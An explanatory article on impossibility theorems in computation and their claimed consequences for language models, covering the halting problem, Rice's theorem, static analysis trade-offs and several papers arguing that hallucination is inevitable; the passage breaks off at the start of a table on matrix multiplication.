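# What impossibility theorems about model errors constrain in practice

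## Undecidability, diagonal arguments and how a checker can fall short

Impossibility theorems about AI errors are mathematical proofs that mistakes of some kind will always remain possible. Some show that no language model can answer every question correctly, and others that no procedure can examine an arbitrary AI system and tell in advance whether it will do harm. The proofs rest mostly on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer can answer with unlimited time and memory.

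Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a perfect automatic checker for almost any question about what programs do. This limits program analysis, the field that builds software for checking other software. Engineers still use automatic checkers to clear aircraft software and to guard operating systems. They can do so because the theorem rules out only a checker that meets several demands at once, and every working tool gives up at least one of them.

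### Programs, inputs and deciders

A program is a finite text of instructions, and an input is a text that the program reads. On a given input, a program either halts, meaning it stops after finitely many steps, or runs forever. Since programs are texts, one program can be the input of another. Compilers and virus scanners, for example, take programs as input.

A decision procedure, or decider, for a yes-or-no question is a program that halts with the right answer on every input. For example, a program can decide whether a number is prime by trying all the smaller divisors. A question is undecidable if it has no decider. Establishing this takes a proof that covers every possible program, since a long record of failed attempts cannot rule out the programs nobody has tried.

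### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program p halts on a given input x. Running p on x gives an answer only if p halts. If p is still running after a year, it may halt later or run forever.

Suppose that someone offers a decider for this question and calls it `halts`. The short proof that Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, present as the common modern one uses the decider as a part of a new program, q:

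```
q(p):
    if halts(p, p) = yes, loop forever
    if halts(p, p) = no, halt
```

Program q takes the text of a program p, runs the decider to predict whether p halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite of the prediction. Suppose q is run on its own text. If the decider answers that q halts, q loops forever, and if it answers that q doesn't halt, q halts, so the decider is wrong either way. The proof assumes nothing about how the decider works, so it applies to any decider that is a program, whether it is ten lines long or contains the largest neural network ever trained.

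This is a diagonal argument. It builds an object that differs from the i-th item of a list at the i-th place, so the object cannot be on the list. The list here contains all programs, ordered by length and then alphabetically. The entries in this table are invented, but the argument works with any entries.

| | on text of P1 | on text of P2 | on text of P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **halts** | loops | halts |
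| P2 | loops | **loops** | halts |
| P3 | halts | halts | **halts** |

Program q reverses the entries in bold, so it loops on P1, halts on P2 and loops on P3. It therefore differs from P1 in the first column, from P2 in the second, and so on down the list. But the list contains every program, so q cannot be a program. The decider was the only part of q that might not be programmable, so the decider cannot exist. Replacing the list of programs with a list of language models gives the theorem that every language model hallucinates. Adding a limit on running time gives the time hierarchy theorem, which some claims about AI agents rely on.

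The contradiction shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. The right answers still exist, because every program either halts or does not, and they form a function that no program can compute. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a version of the proof in 1965, a few lines long, and concluded that the function itself "cannot exist". H. G. ApSimon objected in the same journal, and the blogger egdaylight, who retells the exchange, sides with ApSimon. The proof also doesn't establish how often a decider must fail. It produces, for each supposed decider, a program on which that decider fails, and a tool could fail on such programs while handling nearly everything that people write.

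Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing never discusses halting in that paper, and that his machines were meant to run forever. He did prove that no procedure can tell whether a program will ever print a given symbol, a problem that converts easily into the halting problem. The self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the phrase "halting problem" appears in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit.

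### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to every non-trivial semantic property, meaning any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, so that two programs with the same results on all inputs either both have it or both lack it. "Returns 0 on input 0" is semantic, but "has more than a hundred lines" is not, since adding useless lines to a program can leave its results unchanged. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some do not, as with "halts on every input". "Computes something that a program can compute" is trivial because every program has this property, so a decider for it can always print "yes".

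The proof is a reduction: it shows that a decider for the property would yield a decider for halting. Take any non-trivial semantic property and suppose that a checker C decides it. Consider a program that loops forever on every input, and assume that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, work with the opposite property, which C decides just as well with its answers reversed.) Because the property is non-trivial, some program g has it. Now take any program a and input i, and write down the text of a third program:

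```
t(n):
    run a on i and discard the result
    run g on n and return its result
```

If a halts on i, then t gets past its first line and computes exactly what g computes, so t has the property. If a runs forever on i, then t never reaches its second line, whatever n is, so it lacks the property, just like the program that always loops. We could therefore use C to find out whether a halts on i by giving it the text of t, without running t. Since no decider for halting exists, C cannot exist.

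The same trick works for questions that are not strictly about a program's results. *Static Analysis* (2024), lecture slides from the University of Maryland, applies it to array bounds, which means checking whether a program ever reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. If we make all the accesses in a program *a* safe and then add an out-of-bounds access after its code, a perfect bounds checker would have to work out whether *a* ever finishes.

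### What exactly the theorem rules out

There is no single checker that covers every program, takes account of each program's behavior on every input, always gives an answer and is always right. All of these conditions matter, and readers of the theorem often overlook one.

The requirement that one checker work for every program is the easiest part of Rice's theorem to overlook. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) states that no "effective general method" exists, but adds, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For a single program, a decider always exists. The program either has the property or lacks it, so either a checker that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. Finding out which one may be very hard, and a given system of axioms may be too weak to prove the answer, but Rice's theorem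 does not rule out a proof about one program. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) overlooks this when it argues that the theorem binds a proof about a single fixed program and keeps its force "even when the domain of programs is reduced to a singleton".

Halting can be undecidable even when the program is fixed and only its input varies. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives an example, a short C program called undecidable.c. It reads a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, tries every combination of non-negative whole numbers for the variables, and halts if some combination makes the polynomial zero. By a theorem on Hilbert's tenth problem, no algorithm can tell for every polynomial whether such a combination exists. So no analyser can predict for every input whether this program halts, though the answer is easy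 to find for many particular polynomials.

### Five ways out

According to the University of Oregon's summer-school notes, an analysis can have any two of three properties, but it cannot be automatic, certain to terminate and exact all at once. A designer can therefore choose which one to drop. For a checker that tells safe programs from unsafe ones, the options are as follows.

| Demand given up | What happens on a hard program | Name | Extreme case |
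|---|---|---|---|
| Never pass an unsafe program | The checker lets a real error through | Missed violation | Accept everything |
| Never object to a safe program | The checker warns about or rejects a safe program | False alarm | Reject everything |
| Always give a verdict | The checker returns "don't know" | Abstention | Always return "don't know" |
| Always stop | The checker runs forever | Non-termination | Never return anything |
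| Handle every program | The programmer must rewrite the program | Restricted language | Admit one program, already known to be safe |

The extreme cases are useless, but they show that avoiding one kind of error is easy. Keeping the other kind tolerable is harder. Finished tools rarely run forever, since a user cannot distinguish a checker that will never stop from one that needs another minute. Most tools have a time limit and abstain when they reach it. An abstention becomes a false alarm if a gatekeeper treats "don't know" as "no". Course notes from Georgia Tech describe an analyser whose "true" and "false" verdicts are reliable and whose third verdict, "unknown", leaves the matter open.

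A false alarm usually comes from a simplification. In one example from the University of Maryland slides, a program stores text from the network in a variable x, overwrites x with "hello!", and then passes x to a printing function that attackers can abuse if they control its text. A simple checker gives each variable one label for the whole program, so it labels x as attacker-controlled and raises an alarm, although only harmless text reaches the printing function. Giving x a fresh label at each assignment removes this alarm. The improved checker still raises a false alarm on the slides' next example, a program with two if-statements, because it includes a dangerous path that would need the same condition to be both true and false. Tracking conditions removes that alarm too, but takes more computation. By Rice's theorem, a checker that always stops, misses nothing and covers the full language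 will have false alarms however many such repairs its designers make.

Restricting the programming language helps a checker avoid undecidability only if the restriction also bounds what the checker has to examine. Slides from a Brown University course state that Rice's theorem holds only for Turing-complete languages, meaning those that can express every program, and that without general recursion there is no halting problem. The remark about halting is correct, since every program halts in a language that has only loops with a bound fixed in advance. But Rice proved that other questions stay undecidable even when all programs are guaranteed to halt, and even when they compute only primitive recursive functions, which are roughly what bounded loops can compute. For example, a program can read a number n, simulate another program for n steps, and return 0 if that program has halted by then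 and 1 otherwise. This program always halts, but a checker that could tell whether such a program ever returns 0 would solve the halting problem.

A milder restriction is to allow any program, provided that its author supplies enough extra information to make checking easy. In the 2005 position paper *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues call it a "striking property" of many analyses that a few annotations can turn an undecidable problem into one solvable in time proportional to the program's length. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the programmer, rather than the checker, now does the hard part, which is finding the reason why the program is safe.

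### Sound and complete

In program verification, a checker is sound if every program it declares safe is safe, so it misses no violations. It is complete if it declares every safe program safe, so it raises no false alarms. A sound and complete checker that always halts would be a decider, which Rice's theorem rules out. Type systems, which reject programs that would mix up numbers, texts and functions, are a familiar compromise. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes the type systems in practical use as sound but not complete, and gives the example of a function that applies its argument to itself. The function can be harmless, but the usual type systems reject it.

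Soundness is always relative to some description of the language, which may leave out features of the real one. Smaragdakis (2016) warned in a talk abstract that analyses that are sound for a restricted model of a language are typically not sound for the full language. Slides by Smaragdakis list some of the features responsible, including loading new code at run time and executing text as code.

The literature on bug finding sometimes swaps the words "sound" and "complete". The programme of PLDI's *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools* (2005) opened with a discussion of soundness, and the two position papers listed for it used the word in opposite senses. For Xie and colleagues, a sound tool detects every error of a certain class. According to the summary in Reid (2020), *The soundness of bugs is what matters*, Patrice Godefroid of Bell Laboratories asked instead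 for "sound bugs", meaning bugs that can actually occur. A lecture at the Korean university POSTECH (2025) still defines a sound bug finder as one that reports only real bugs.

In logic, a system is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves everything true. Which errors soundness excludes in a tool depends on what the tool asserts. Soundness excludes missed violations if the tool asserts "this program is safe", and false alarms if it asserts "here is a bug". Readers told that a tool is sound therefore need to find out which error it avoids. From here on, "sound" has the verifier's sense, meaning that the checker misses no violations.

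### Decidable and confirmable

Some undecidable properties are still confirmable, meaning that an algorithm can eventually output yes for everything that has the property and never for anything that lacks it, though it may run forever on the latter. Computability theorists call such properties "semi-decidable" or "recursively enumerable". The University of Scranton's *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18* express the difference between deciding and confirming in code, where a decision method always returns true or false, while a recognition method must return true in the right cases but may otherwise never return. Halting is confirmable because an algorithm can run the program and output yes if it stops.

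No algorithm can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. If one could, we could alternate its steps with those of an algorithm that confirms halting. One of the two would eventually succeed, so together they would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) applies this argument to the automatic testing of compilers, which must also translate programs that never stop. No test generator can produce all the non-halting programs and only those, so tests of a compiler's behaviour on them always cover a narrower class.

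Safety properties tend to have the same asymmetry. For example, a program might be required never to delete a certain file, whatever its input. A search that tries more and more inputs for more and more steps will eventually find a violation if there is one. No comparable search eventually confirms compliance for every program that follows the rule. For some properties, such as halting on every input, no search can confirm every case of compliance or every case of violation.

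The distinction also separates two kinds of safeguard. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on gatekeeping AI agents, discusses a result of Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider that analysis before a program runs can enforce exactly the decidable policies, while a monitor that watches the run and can stop it can enforce only policies whose violations are confirmable. Many sound checkers replace exact values with approximations such as "some positive number". Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) proved in *Elusive but Coverable* that, for any non-trivial approximation of this kind, no algorithm can list all and only the programs on which the approximation loses no precision from a given starting condition.

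### Finite memory

The theorems assume machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. The C program undecidable.c depends on this assumption because it numbers its candidate solutions with a counter that can grow without limit. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* notes that a fixed-width counter would run through its range in finite time, so the program would always stop.

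Finite memory makes halting decidable in principle. A machine with n bits of memory, including the bits that store its position in the program, has 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs without outside input or randomness for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from there it will repeat the same steps forever. A decider can therefore simulate the machine, count the steps, and report that it never halts once the count passes 2ⁿ.

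For a machine with a million bits of memory, about 125 kilobytes, the number of possible states has roughly 301,000 digits, while the age of the universe in seconds has 18. The decider also needs memory for its counter on top of its copy of the machine, so a computer cannot apply this method to another computer of its own size. Exhaustive checking works when the number of states is small. For larger programs, a checker has to treat vast numbers of states as one, and this approximation causes false alarms.

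## The theorem that every language model hallucinates

A language model is a program that reads a text (the prompt) and writes a continuation piece by piece. People usually say it hallucinates when it confidently states something false. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design, training data or prompt. Their proof is a diagonal argument like the one for the halting problem, and it depends on a definition of hallucination much wider than the usual one.

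### The formal world

Nobody has a precise general account of what makes a sentence true, so Xu and colleagues replace the real world with a "formal world", a function f that assigns exactly one correct output, f(s), to every possible input text s. A model h is wrong on s if its output h(s) differs from f(s) in any way. If the correct output is "Paris", then "Lyon", "It is Paris" and "I don't know" are all wrong.

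The model can be any program that halts with an output on every input. During training it receives correct pairs (s, f(s)) one after another, with no limit on their number. Xu and colleagues say that the model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f(s) on at least one input s. To avoid hallucinating, a model must at some stage match f on all of the infinitely many possible inputs, whatever their length.

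The next question is whether any training procedure can achieve this for every f. The idealised models have some advantages over real ones, since their training data never run out and never contain a mistake.

### The diagonal table

By Theorem 1, for any collection of models that a program can list one after another, there is a computable f with respect to which every model in the collection hallucinates. Xu and colleagues point out that all current models belong to such a collection because they run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

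The proof builds f from a table. Here are three invented models and three inputs:

| | "Capital of France?" | "2 + 3 = ?" | "Is a shark a fish?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **Paris** | 5 | yes |
| Model 1 | Paris | **5** | yes |
| Model 2 | Lyon | 6 | **no** |
| Truth f | not Paris | not 5 | not no |

The proof needs an operation that turns any text into a different one. The operation here puts "not" in front. Applying it to the entries in bold gives the last row, which the proof defines as the truth. Model 0 is wrong on the first input because the only correct output is now "not Paris". Model 1 is wrong on the second input and Model 2 on the third. With infinitely many models and inputs, the construction continues down the diagonal in the same way.

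This f is computable. To find the correct output for input number i, a program takes model number i from the list, runs it on that input and puts "not" in front of the result. The run always finishes because every model halts.

The full proof must also cover training, since a model's answers change as it learns. Each training state gets its own row, with model i after j examples in row k = (i+j)(i+j+1)/2 + j. Row 0 is model 0 before training, row 1 is model 1 before training, and row 2 is model 0 after one example. Because k is never smaller than j, the state in row k has trained on at most the first k inputs. The proof can therefore define the correct answers one input at a time. At each step, the state is trained on answers already defined, and the correct answer to the next input is defined to be different from that state's output.

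The proof defines f from the models' own outputs, so f does not describe a pre-existing world that the models fail to match.

### From one error to infinitely many

A single error per model might not matter much, so Theorem 2 provides an f with respect to which every model on the list is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The correct output for input i must now differ from the outputs of Models 0 to i. In the table, the correct answer to the shark question could be neither "yes" nor "no", so it might be "perhaps". Model 0 is then wrong on every input, Model 1 is wrong on every input from the second onwards, and in general Model k can be right only on the first k inputs.

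Theorem 3 extends both results to any computable model by applying them to a list that contains only that model. The truth then differs from model to model, as Xu and colleagues state in a footnote. It has to, because the program that computes a given truth reproduces it without error. For example, a model that always prints "5" never hallucinates in the world where "5" is always correct. The theorem therefore means that each model errs in some world, not that there is one computable world in which all models err.

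A fourth theorem uses a more familiar kind of constructed truth, a ranking such as an order of films from best to worst. For any model, there is a computable ranking about which the model gives wrong answers even after training on comparisons taken from it. The proof again constructs the ranking for that particular model. Xu and colleagues adapted this result from Mark Gold's 1967 work on language learning.

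### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes nothing about language models except that they always halt with an output. It therefore applies to every other program that does so, including the software of an ideal pocket calculator. There is a function whose value for "2 + 3" is "not 5", and the calculator fails to compute it, but nobody would call this a fault.

The proof also doesn't show how often errors occur, because it doesn't depend on how often people ask each question. It doesn't identify real questions on which a model fails, either. Model 0 is wrong about France in the table only because that question comes first. If we swapped the first two columns, its guaranteed error would be on the question about the sum instead.

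Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hallucination is inevitable in practice, reasoning that the formal world is part of the real one. This follows only if people actually ask some type of question whose correct answers the models cannot compute. The diagonal construction doesn't supply one, so the paper lists candidates separately. One is whether a statement of first-order logic follows from another. This is undecidable, so a model that always answers yes or no must sometimes be wrong. Others rely on limits to running time, and some of those also assume that P differs from NP.

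Xu and colleagues tested models on some of the candidates, including the rankings of their fourth theorem. A simpler task was to list every string of a given length over a given alphabet. The number of strings over two letters doubles with each extra letter of length, so no polynomial-time model can write the list for every length. The two best of the five models tested, both versions of GPT-4, succeeded up to length six and failed at seven. At length seven, the answer has only 128 strings, or 896 characters, far less than the models could handle at once. The researchers call the results consistent with their theory but find it surprising that models fail on such short answers. The time bound cannot explain these failures, because it applies only as the length grows without limit, and 128 strings take little time to write. The prompt also ruled out answering with a script, although a script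 of a few lines would solve the problem.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for errors on problems a model can compute, and that it offers little insight into probabilities. Most of the false names, dates and references that users complain about are responses to questions with short, fixed answers, which a program could store.

### What Xu and colleagues conclude

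The paper's first practical conclusion is that a model cannot reduce its own hallucinations to zero. Asking it to reason step by step or to verify its answer may remove many errors, but the model and its checking routine still form one program, so the theorem applies to them together. It also applies to several models that vote on an answer.

The paper also concludes that language models "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making" without external aids such as programmed safeguards, a knowledge base or human control. It calls this a direct corollary of the theorem. The conclusion may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The same reasoning would rule out any autopilot, since an autopilot is also a program and some function differs from the one it computes. Whether a program is safe for a particular job depends on the inputs it will receive and on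 the job's specification, neither of which is part of the theorem.

The paper makes two exceptions, one of which is for refusals. A model that refuses every question does not hallucinate, and a model may say "I don't know" any number of times before it answers a question. Once it answers a question from outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some formal world. This exception requires changing the original definition, under which "I don't know" is an error whenever f gives a different output. Separate theorems cover what abstention can and cannot achieve.

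The other exception is for models that use search engines, databases, calculators or code. According to Xu and colleagues, Theorem 3 does not apply to these because the model receives information about f beyond its training pairs. Whether this is right depends on whether the truth or the tool is fixed first. If we first fix a model together with its database and calculator, the combination is one program, and the diagonal construction produces a truth on which it errs. If the truth is fixed first and is computable, we can supply a tool that computes it, and the errors disappear. Engineers are usually in the second situation, because the correct answers they need, such as the sum of 2 and 3, do not depend on which tools they build.

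### Arguments from the halting problem

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) go further in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, claiming that every stage of a language model's work, from collecting training data to checking facts afterwards, has a non-zero probability of causing hallucinations, and that no improvement can reduce that probability to zero. They call such errors "structural hallucinations".

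Their central argument starts from an earlier result that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can simulate any Turing machine. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every model and prompt, whether the output will ever end. They infer that a model cannot know what it will generate, and so can generate anything, including false statements.

The undecidability claim holds for idealised models with unlimited output. In practice, as Xu and colleagues mention, generation ends at a special stopping symbol or after a fixed number of steps. The later inference from "cannot predict its output" to "can generate anything" is a mistake even for ideal models, because undecidability does not imply that any particular program can produce false statements. For example, a program that prints "I don't know" and stops will never print anything else. A system can also check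 its output without predicting it, by finishing a draft and examining it before showing it to anyone.

Other parts of the paper have similar problems. To show that training data are always incomplete, Banerjee and colleagues consider a model that outputs the claim that some true facts are outside its training data. They count this claim as a hallucination even if it is true, because nothing in the data can verify it. To show that retrieving a fact is undecidable, they define the task as deciding whether a machine accepts one given string *and no other*. They then use a hypothetical decider for this task to find out whether the machine accepts the string at all. The reduction fails because, for a machine that accepts every string, the answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. Rice's theorem does imply that their version of the task is undecidable, but that task is to predict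 the behaviour of an arbitrary machine, which is very different from finding a sentence in a document.

The paper ends with a demonstration in which Banerjee and colleagues asked chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a random five-word sentence, preceded by announcements of how many words were left. They told the chatbots to keep adding announcements until no more were possible. Another announcement can always be added, so the full answer would have to begin "at infinity". Banerjee and colleagues take the chatbots' failure as confirmation of all their claims. No person could complete this task either, and a correct reply would be that it is impossible.

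### Later versions of the diagonal result

Several later papers repeat the diagonal theorem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates Theorems 1 and 2, but its proofs contain two slips that the original proofs avoid. The first is the claim that a program can list all computable models because there are only countably many of them. If that were so, the diagonal truth would itself be a computable model on the list, and it would have to differ from itself. The second is in the proof of the infinite version, which contradicts model number k mod (k+1) on input k. This number is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once.

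The paper's section on halting is more useful, because the correct answers there do not depend on the model. Suppose a model answers "halts" or "runs forever" for every program and is wrong on only finitely many. We could then decide the halting problem by storing the correct answers for those programs in a table and using the model for the rest. Turing proved that this is impossible, so any model that always gives one of the two answers must be wrong on infinitely many programs. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) describes the general point about forced yes-or-no answers as "just the usual undecidability argument". The result gives no estimate of how many errors a model would make on programs that people write.

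Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, extend the diagonal argument to models that choose their outputs at random. They prove that each model gives some wrong answer a probability of at least one divided by the number of possible outputs, which is practically zero when the outputs can be texts of any length. They also claim an "absolute escape" for models that retrieve information. They represent retrieval as a connection to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question. Their proof defines the truth as whatever the oracle answers, so a model that repeats the oracle is right by definition. This does not show that searching real documents leads to correct answers.

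Surveys mostly repeat the result. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) restates the theorems of Xu and colleagues without adding to them. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) argues more loosely that models must hallucinate about statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, but a model can truthfully say that such a statement has no proof or disproof. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) still cites both 2024 papers under the heading "The Theoretical Ceiling", next to statistical results that do bound error rates under certain conditions. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a different kind of impossibility theorem, about conflicts between desirable properties when a model combines information to answer a single query.

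### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal theorem but deny that it explains any practical problem. They even prove a version in which every computable model errs infinitely often on the same single truth. That truth cannot be computable, since a program that computed it would be a model that never errs. They also allow several acceptable outputs for each input. When a statement can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, saying so is an acceptable output.

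Their objection is that an infinite set of errors can have a very small probability. In lecture slides with the same title, Suzuki gives an example in which input number k occurs with probability (1/2)ᵏ⁺¹. Suppose a model is right on inputs 0 to 19 and wrong on all the others. It makes infinitely many errors, but their total probability is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues define a model's hallucination probability as the chance that it gives an unacceptable output on an input drawn at random from the distribution of inputs in use. Their Theorem 21 states that there is a training method that can make this probability as small as we like. For any tolerances ε_H and ε_T greater than zero, the method, given enough training examples, has a probability of at least 1 − ε_T of producing a model whose hallucination probability is below ε_H. The tolerance ε_T allows for bad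 luck in the choice of training data.

This holds for every truth, computable or not, and for every distribution of inputs. The examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and their outputs must be acceptable. If we know an upper limit on how often long inputs occur, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Otherwise, a sufficient number still exists, but it depends on the unknown distribution.

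This is consistent with the diagonal theorem. In the construction for Theorem 2, the model in row k can be right on the first k inputs, so a model that is right on more of the early inputs must be further down the list. Each additional batch of data can produce a better model. Each model still errs on infinitely many inputs, but those inputs can become less and less likely.

### A program that memorises its training data

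The training method in the proof is extremely simple. Suzuki and colleagues call it the Rote Memorizer:

```
train(examples):
    for each pair (s, y) in examples, set table[s] = y

answer(s):
    if s is in the table, return table[s]
    otherwise, return the empty text
```

This works because we can choose a length n such that inputs longer than n have a total probability below ε_H/2. Only finitely many texts have length n or less, so if we draw enough examples, the table will very probably contain all of them except some so rare that their total probability is also below ε_H/2. The program can go wrong only on long inputs and on these rare short ones, so its hallucination probability is below ε_H. The program does not generalize, so an example with "2 + 3" does not help it answer "3 + 2". Suzuki and colleagues say that the program is a tool for the proof and do not recommend using it.

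Their formula for a sufficient number of examples is

m = (K / t) × ln(K / 2t), where K = |Σ|ⁿ⁺¹.

Here |Σ| is the number of characters in the alphabet, and t is the upper limit on the probability that an input is longer than n. This t must be less than half of the smaller tolerance. (The formula in the paper's proposition has Σ*, the set of all texts, in place of Σ. The proof shows that this is a misprint.)

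Suppose both tolerances are 1% and t is 0.4%. With an alphabet of two letters and n = 10, K is 2¹¹ = 2,048, so K / t is 512,000. The logarithm of 2,048 / 0.008 is about 12.45, and the product is about 6.4 million examples. Only 2,047 texts have 10 or fewer letters, but the program needs many more examples than that because uncommon texts seldom turn up. The other rows use an alphabet of 26 letters and a space.

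| Characters in alphabet | Length n | Texts of length n or less | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,047 | 6.4 million |
| 27 | 5 | 14.9 million | 2.4 trillion |
| 27 | 10 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 27 | 20 | 4.4 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10³⁴ |

Xu and colleagues describe training collections as usually containing trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Even if every token were a complete example, there would be millions of times too few for inputs of up to ten characters. Ordinary prompts are longer than that (the phrase "capital of france" has 17 characters), so nobody could collect enough data for them.

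The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, so fewer may be enough in a particular case. But Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the data needed grows exponentially for every training method. If the answers to different questions are unrelated, examples of some questions don't help with the others. They derive this growth from the no-free-lunch theorem in learning theory. In their version, if the number of examples is at most half the number of possible inputs and the possible outputs are unlimited, then for every training method there are a truth and a distribution of inputs that make the average hallucination probability at least one half. Unlike the diagonal theorem, this result bounds an error rate, but both hold only for a truth chosen to be difficult.

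In real language, answers are related to one another, and models can learn from far less data than the memorising program needs. Suzuki and colleagues stress that their huge numbers do not apply to practical models. Proving that a model will succeed with a realistic amount of data would require assumptions about the structure of language, and they say it is hard to find ones that are both true and mathematically convenient.

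They conclude that we should blame troublesome hallucinations in practice on the data or the algorithm, not on an "innate" limit derived from a diagonal argument. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites the diagonal theorem to explain why a chatbot invented a reference. But the proof doesn't show that better data or algorithms can bring the error rate down to a given level with a practical amount of resources, because the only method it supplies is the memorising program.

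Whether a small probability of error is acceptable also depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues compare tolerating such errors to data compression, where Claude Shannon's source coding theorem lets engineers ignore a very large set of messages because their total probability is tiny. They grant that what is acceptable may differ between fields. At one error per million answers, a service that gives a billion answers a day would make about a thousand errors daily.

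The guarantee also fails if someone chooses the inputs deliberately, because it holds only for prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. An attacker can try unusual prompts until the model gives a wrong answer. This would be easy against the memorising program, which fails on any text missing from its table.

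## The claim that AI agents cannot do or check complex tasks

The diagonal theorem applies to a model however long it runs. *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues instead from the limited computation a model performs. It concludes that language models cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity or check whether others have carried them out correctly. It draws the same conclusion about agents, systems in which a model takes actions, such as running programs or booking flights, with little supervision.

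The paper drew little notice until Wired featured it in January 2026. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, wrote it with his son Varin. "There is no way they can be reliable," Vishal Sikka told Wired, according to Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

### The cost of one pass

Language models process text as tokens, and a transformer represents each token by a list of d numbers. In self-attention, it compares every token with every other by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A text of N tokens has N² ordered pairs, and each comparison requires d multiplications, so self-attention takes about N²·d operations. The number of operations in the other steps grows only in proportion to N, and Sikka and Sikka use N²·d as the operation count for the whole model.

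The number of operations a model performs depends on the length of the prompt, not its difficulty. Sikka and Sikka found that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt they measured, whether the prompt was a question about renewable energy or a small algebra problem. They infer that a model cannot correctly do a task that needs more operations than the model performs on the prompt describing it.

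### The time hierarchy theorem

To turn this intuition into a theorem, Sikka and Sikka use a result that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The time hierarchy theorem states that programs can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. For example, there are yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in roughly n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but that no program can solve in a fixed multiple of n² steps. The proof is the halting argument with a clock added:

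```
d(p):
    n = length of p
    run p on its own text for at most n³ steps
    if p has answered yes, answer no
    otherwise, answer yes
```

Program d always stops, after about n³ steps plus some overhead for simulating p and counting. Suppose that some program p gives the same answers as d in at most 100n² steps. We can assume that the text of p has more than 100 characters, since we can pad a shorter program with useless comments. Then 100n² is less than n³ when the input is p's own text, so p finishes in time when d runs p on that text, and d gives the opposite answer. This contradicts the assumption that p and d agree. The same argument works with any other number in place of 100.

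In Theorem 1, Sikka and Sikka state that a language model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response" if its prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity "O(n³) or higher", where n is less than N. In their proof, they cite the hierarchy theorem and conclude that models will fail at any task that needs more than N²·d time.

### From some hard problems to every hard task

The hierarchy theorem shows that particular problems are hard, such as predicting the answers of d, but it doesn't show that any familiar task is hard. That requires a lower bound for the task, meaning a proof that every possible algorithm for it takes at least a certain time. O(n³) is an upper bound, meaning that some algorithm needs at most about n³ steps. An upper bound can be far higher than the time a task needs, so adding two numbers is also O(n³). Read literally, Theorem 1 would therefore imply that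 models hallucinate whenever they add two numbers.

Even a true lower bound of this kind concerns the worst case. A program that runs in less time than the bound requires must fail on some inputs, but it can be right on many others. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that a response "may accidentally be correct", but still count it as a hallucination because the model did not carry out the task properly. Xu and colleagues count only wrong outputs. Under Sikka and Sikka's wider definition, a proof that a model hallucinates on a task doesn't show that it ever gives a wrong answer.

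### Strings, matrices and routes

The paper's first example, which Xu and colleagues also used, is listing every string of a given length. With k tokens in each string and n tokens to choose from, the list has nᵏ entries, so the lower bound is correct. But a model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so its computation grows with the list. The practical obstacle is the list's length. With two letters and k = 20, it has 1,048,576 strings and about 21 million letters. Sikka and Sikka also claim that a model cannot compute how many strings there are. This is a mistake, since the answer is nᵏ, which takes only a few multiplications.

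The paper's second example is matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, which is fewer than N². The prompt has to contain all 2n² entries, so if each entry takes one token, N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴.

| Side of each matrix, n | Entries in the prompt, 2n² | Schoolbook multiplications, n³ | N² |
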